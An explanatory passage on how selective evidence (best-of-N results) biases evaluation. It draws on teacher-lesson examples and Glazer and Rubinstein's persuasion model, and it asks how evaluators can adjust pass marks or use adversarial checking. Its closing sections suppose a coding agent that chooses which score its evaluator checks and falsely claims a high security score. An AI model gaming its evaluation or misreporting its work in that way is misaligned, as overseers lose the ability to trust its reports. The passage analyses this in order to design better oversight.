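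Whether selection helps or harms depends on how the results vary, as measured by the reverse hazard rate, which is the probability density at a given score divided by the probability of scoring that much or less. Selection always helps if the logarithm of this rate has a property called supermodularity, and always harms if it has the opposite property. Roughly, the condition describes how sharply the top scores separate good performers from bad ones. Selection helps when the noise is normally distributed, meaning it follows a bell curve.

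Suppose the quality of a teacher's lessons varies around a true level of 60 points with a standard deviation of 10. An observer sees only one lesson but scores it perfectly. If the teacher records ten lessons and submits the best, its score will average 75.4. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in the observer's estimate of the teacher's true level.

| Lesson seen | What the observer does | Typical error |
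|---|---|---|
| Random | Takes the score at face value | 10.0 points |
| Best of ten, observer doesn't know | Takes the score at face value | 16.5 points |
| Best of ten, observer knows | Subtracts 15.4 points | 5.9 points |

An observer who knows that a lesson is the teacher's best of ten can judge the teacher more accurately from it than from a random lesson. The best of ten varies less than a single lesson because a teacher's ten lessons are rarely all terrible.

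This could also explain why Ho and Kane found that the order of teachers stayed the same. If a second teacher has a true level of 70, a random lesson from each puts the two in the right order 76% of the time. The best of ten lessons from each does so about 89% of the time. The observer doesn't need to know about the selection, because it raises both scores equally. But if only the weaker teacher chooses, that teacher will look better about two times in three.

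People comparing AI systems face the same difficulty if one company shows its best result out of fifty and another shows its first. To correct for the selection, they need to know both that a company picked its best result and how many attempts it made.

Selection can make judgments less accurate even when the observer knows about it. In a 2017 draft, Di Tillio and colleagues link this to thick tails, where extreme results are fairly common. Suppose luck adds 40 points to one lesson in 20. A set of ten lessons then has a 40% chance of containing at least one of these, so a top score of 100 could come from an excellent teacher or an ordinary one who got lucky. After subtracting the average boost, the observer's typical error is about 13 points with a random lesson and 15 with the best of ten.

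### Letting the evaluator decide what to check

An evaluator can also change the rules to make choosing flattering evidence less useful. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) analysed a speaker who wants a listener to accept a request. Whether the request is justified depends on two facts. The speaker knows both, but the listener can check only one. Before the conversation, the listener commits to a rule for what to check and when to accept.

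Suppose a coding agent wants approval for its work, which has a quality score and a security score. Each score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the work deserves approval if the two add up to at least 100. The evaluator has time to check only one score and approves the work if that score reaches a pass mark.

| Who chooses the score | Pass mark | Wrongly approved | Wrongly rejected | Total errors |
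|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, at random | 50 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Agent | 50 | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Agent | 67 | 11% | 6% | 17% |

If the evaluator keeps the same pass mark when the agent chooses, the total number of errors doesn't change, but all of them favour the agent. If the evaluator raises the pass mark to about 67, the agent's choice becomes more useful than a random one. The score shows whether at least one part is very good.

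The listener in Glazer and Rubinstein's model can also hear the speaker's claims before choosing which fact to check. Suppose the agent claims scores of 80 for both quality and security, but only the quality score is true. If the agent chooses what the evaluator checks, it will offer quality every time. An evaluator who picks one score at random will catch the lie half the time. If an honest opponent points to the security score, the evaluator will catch the lie every time.
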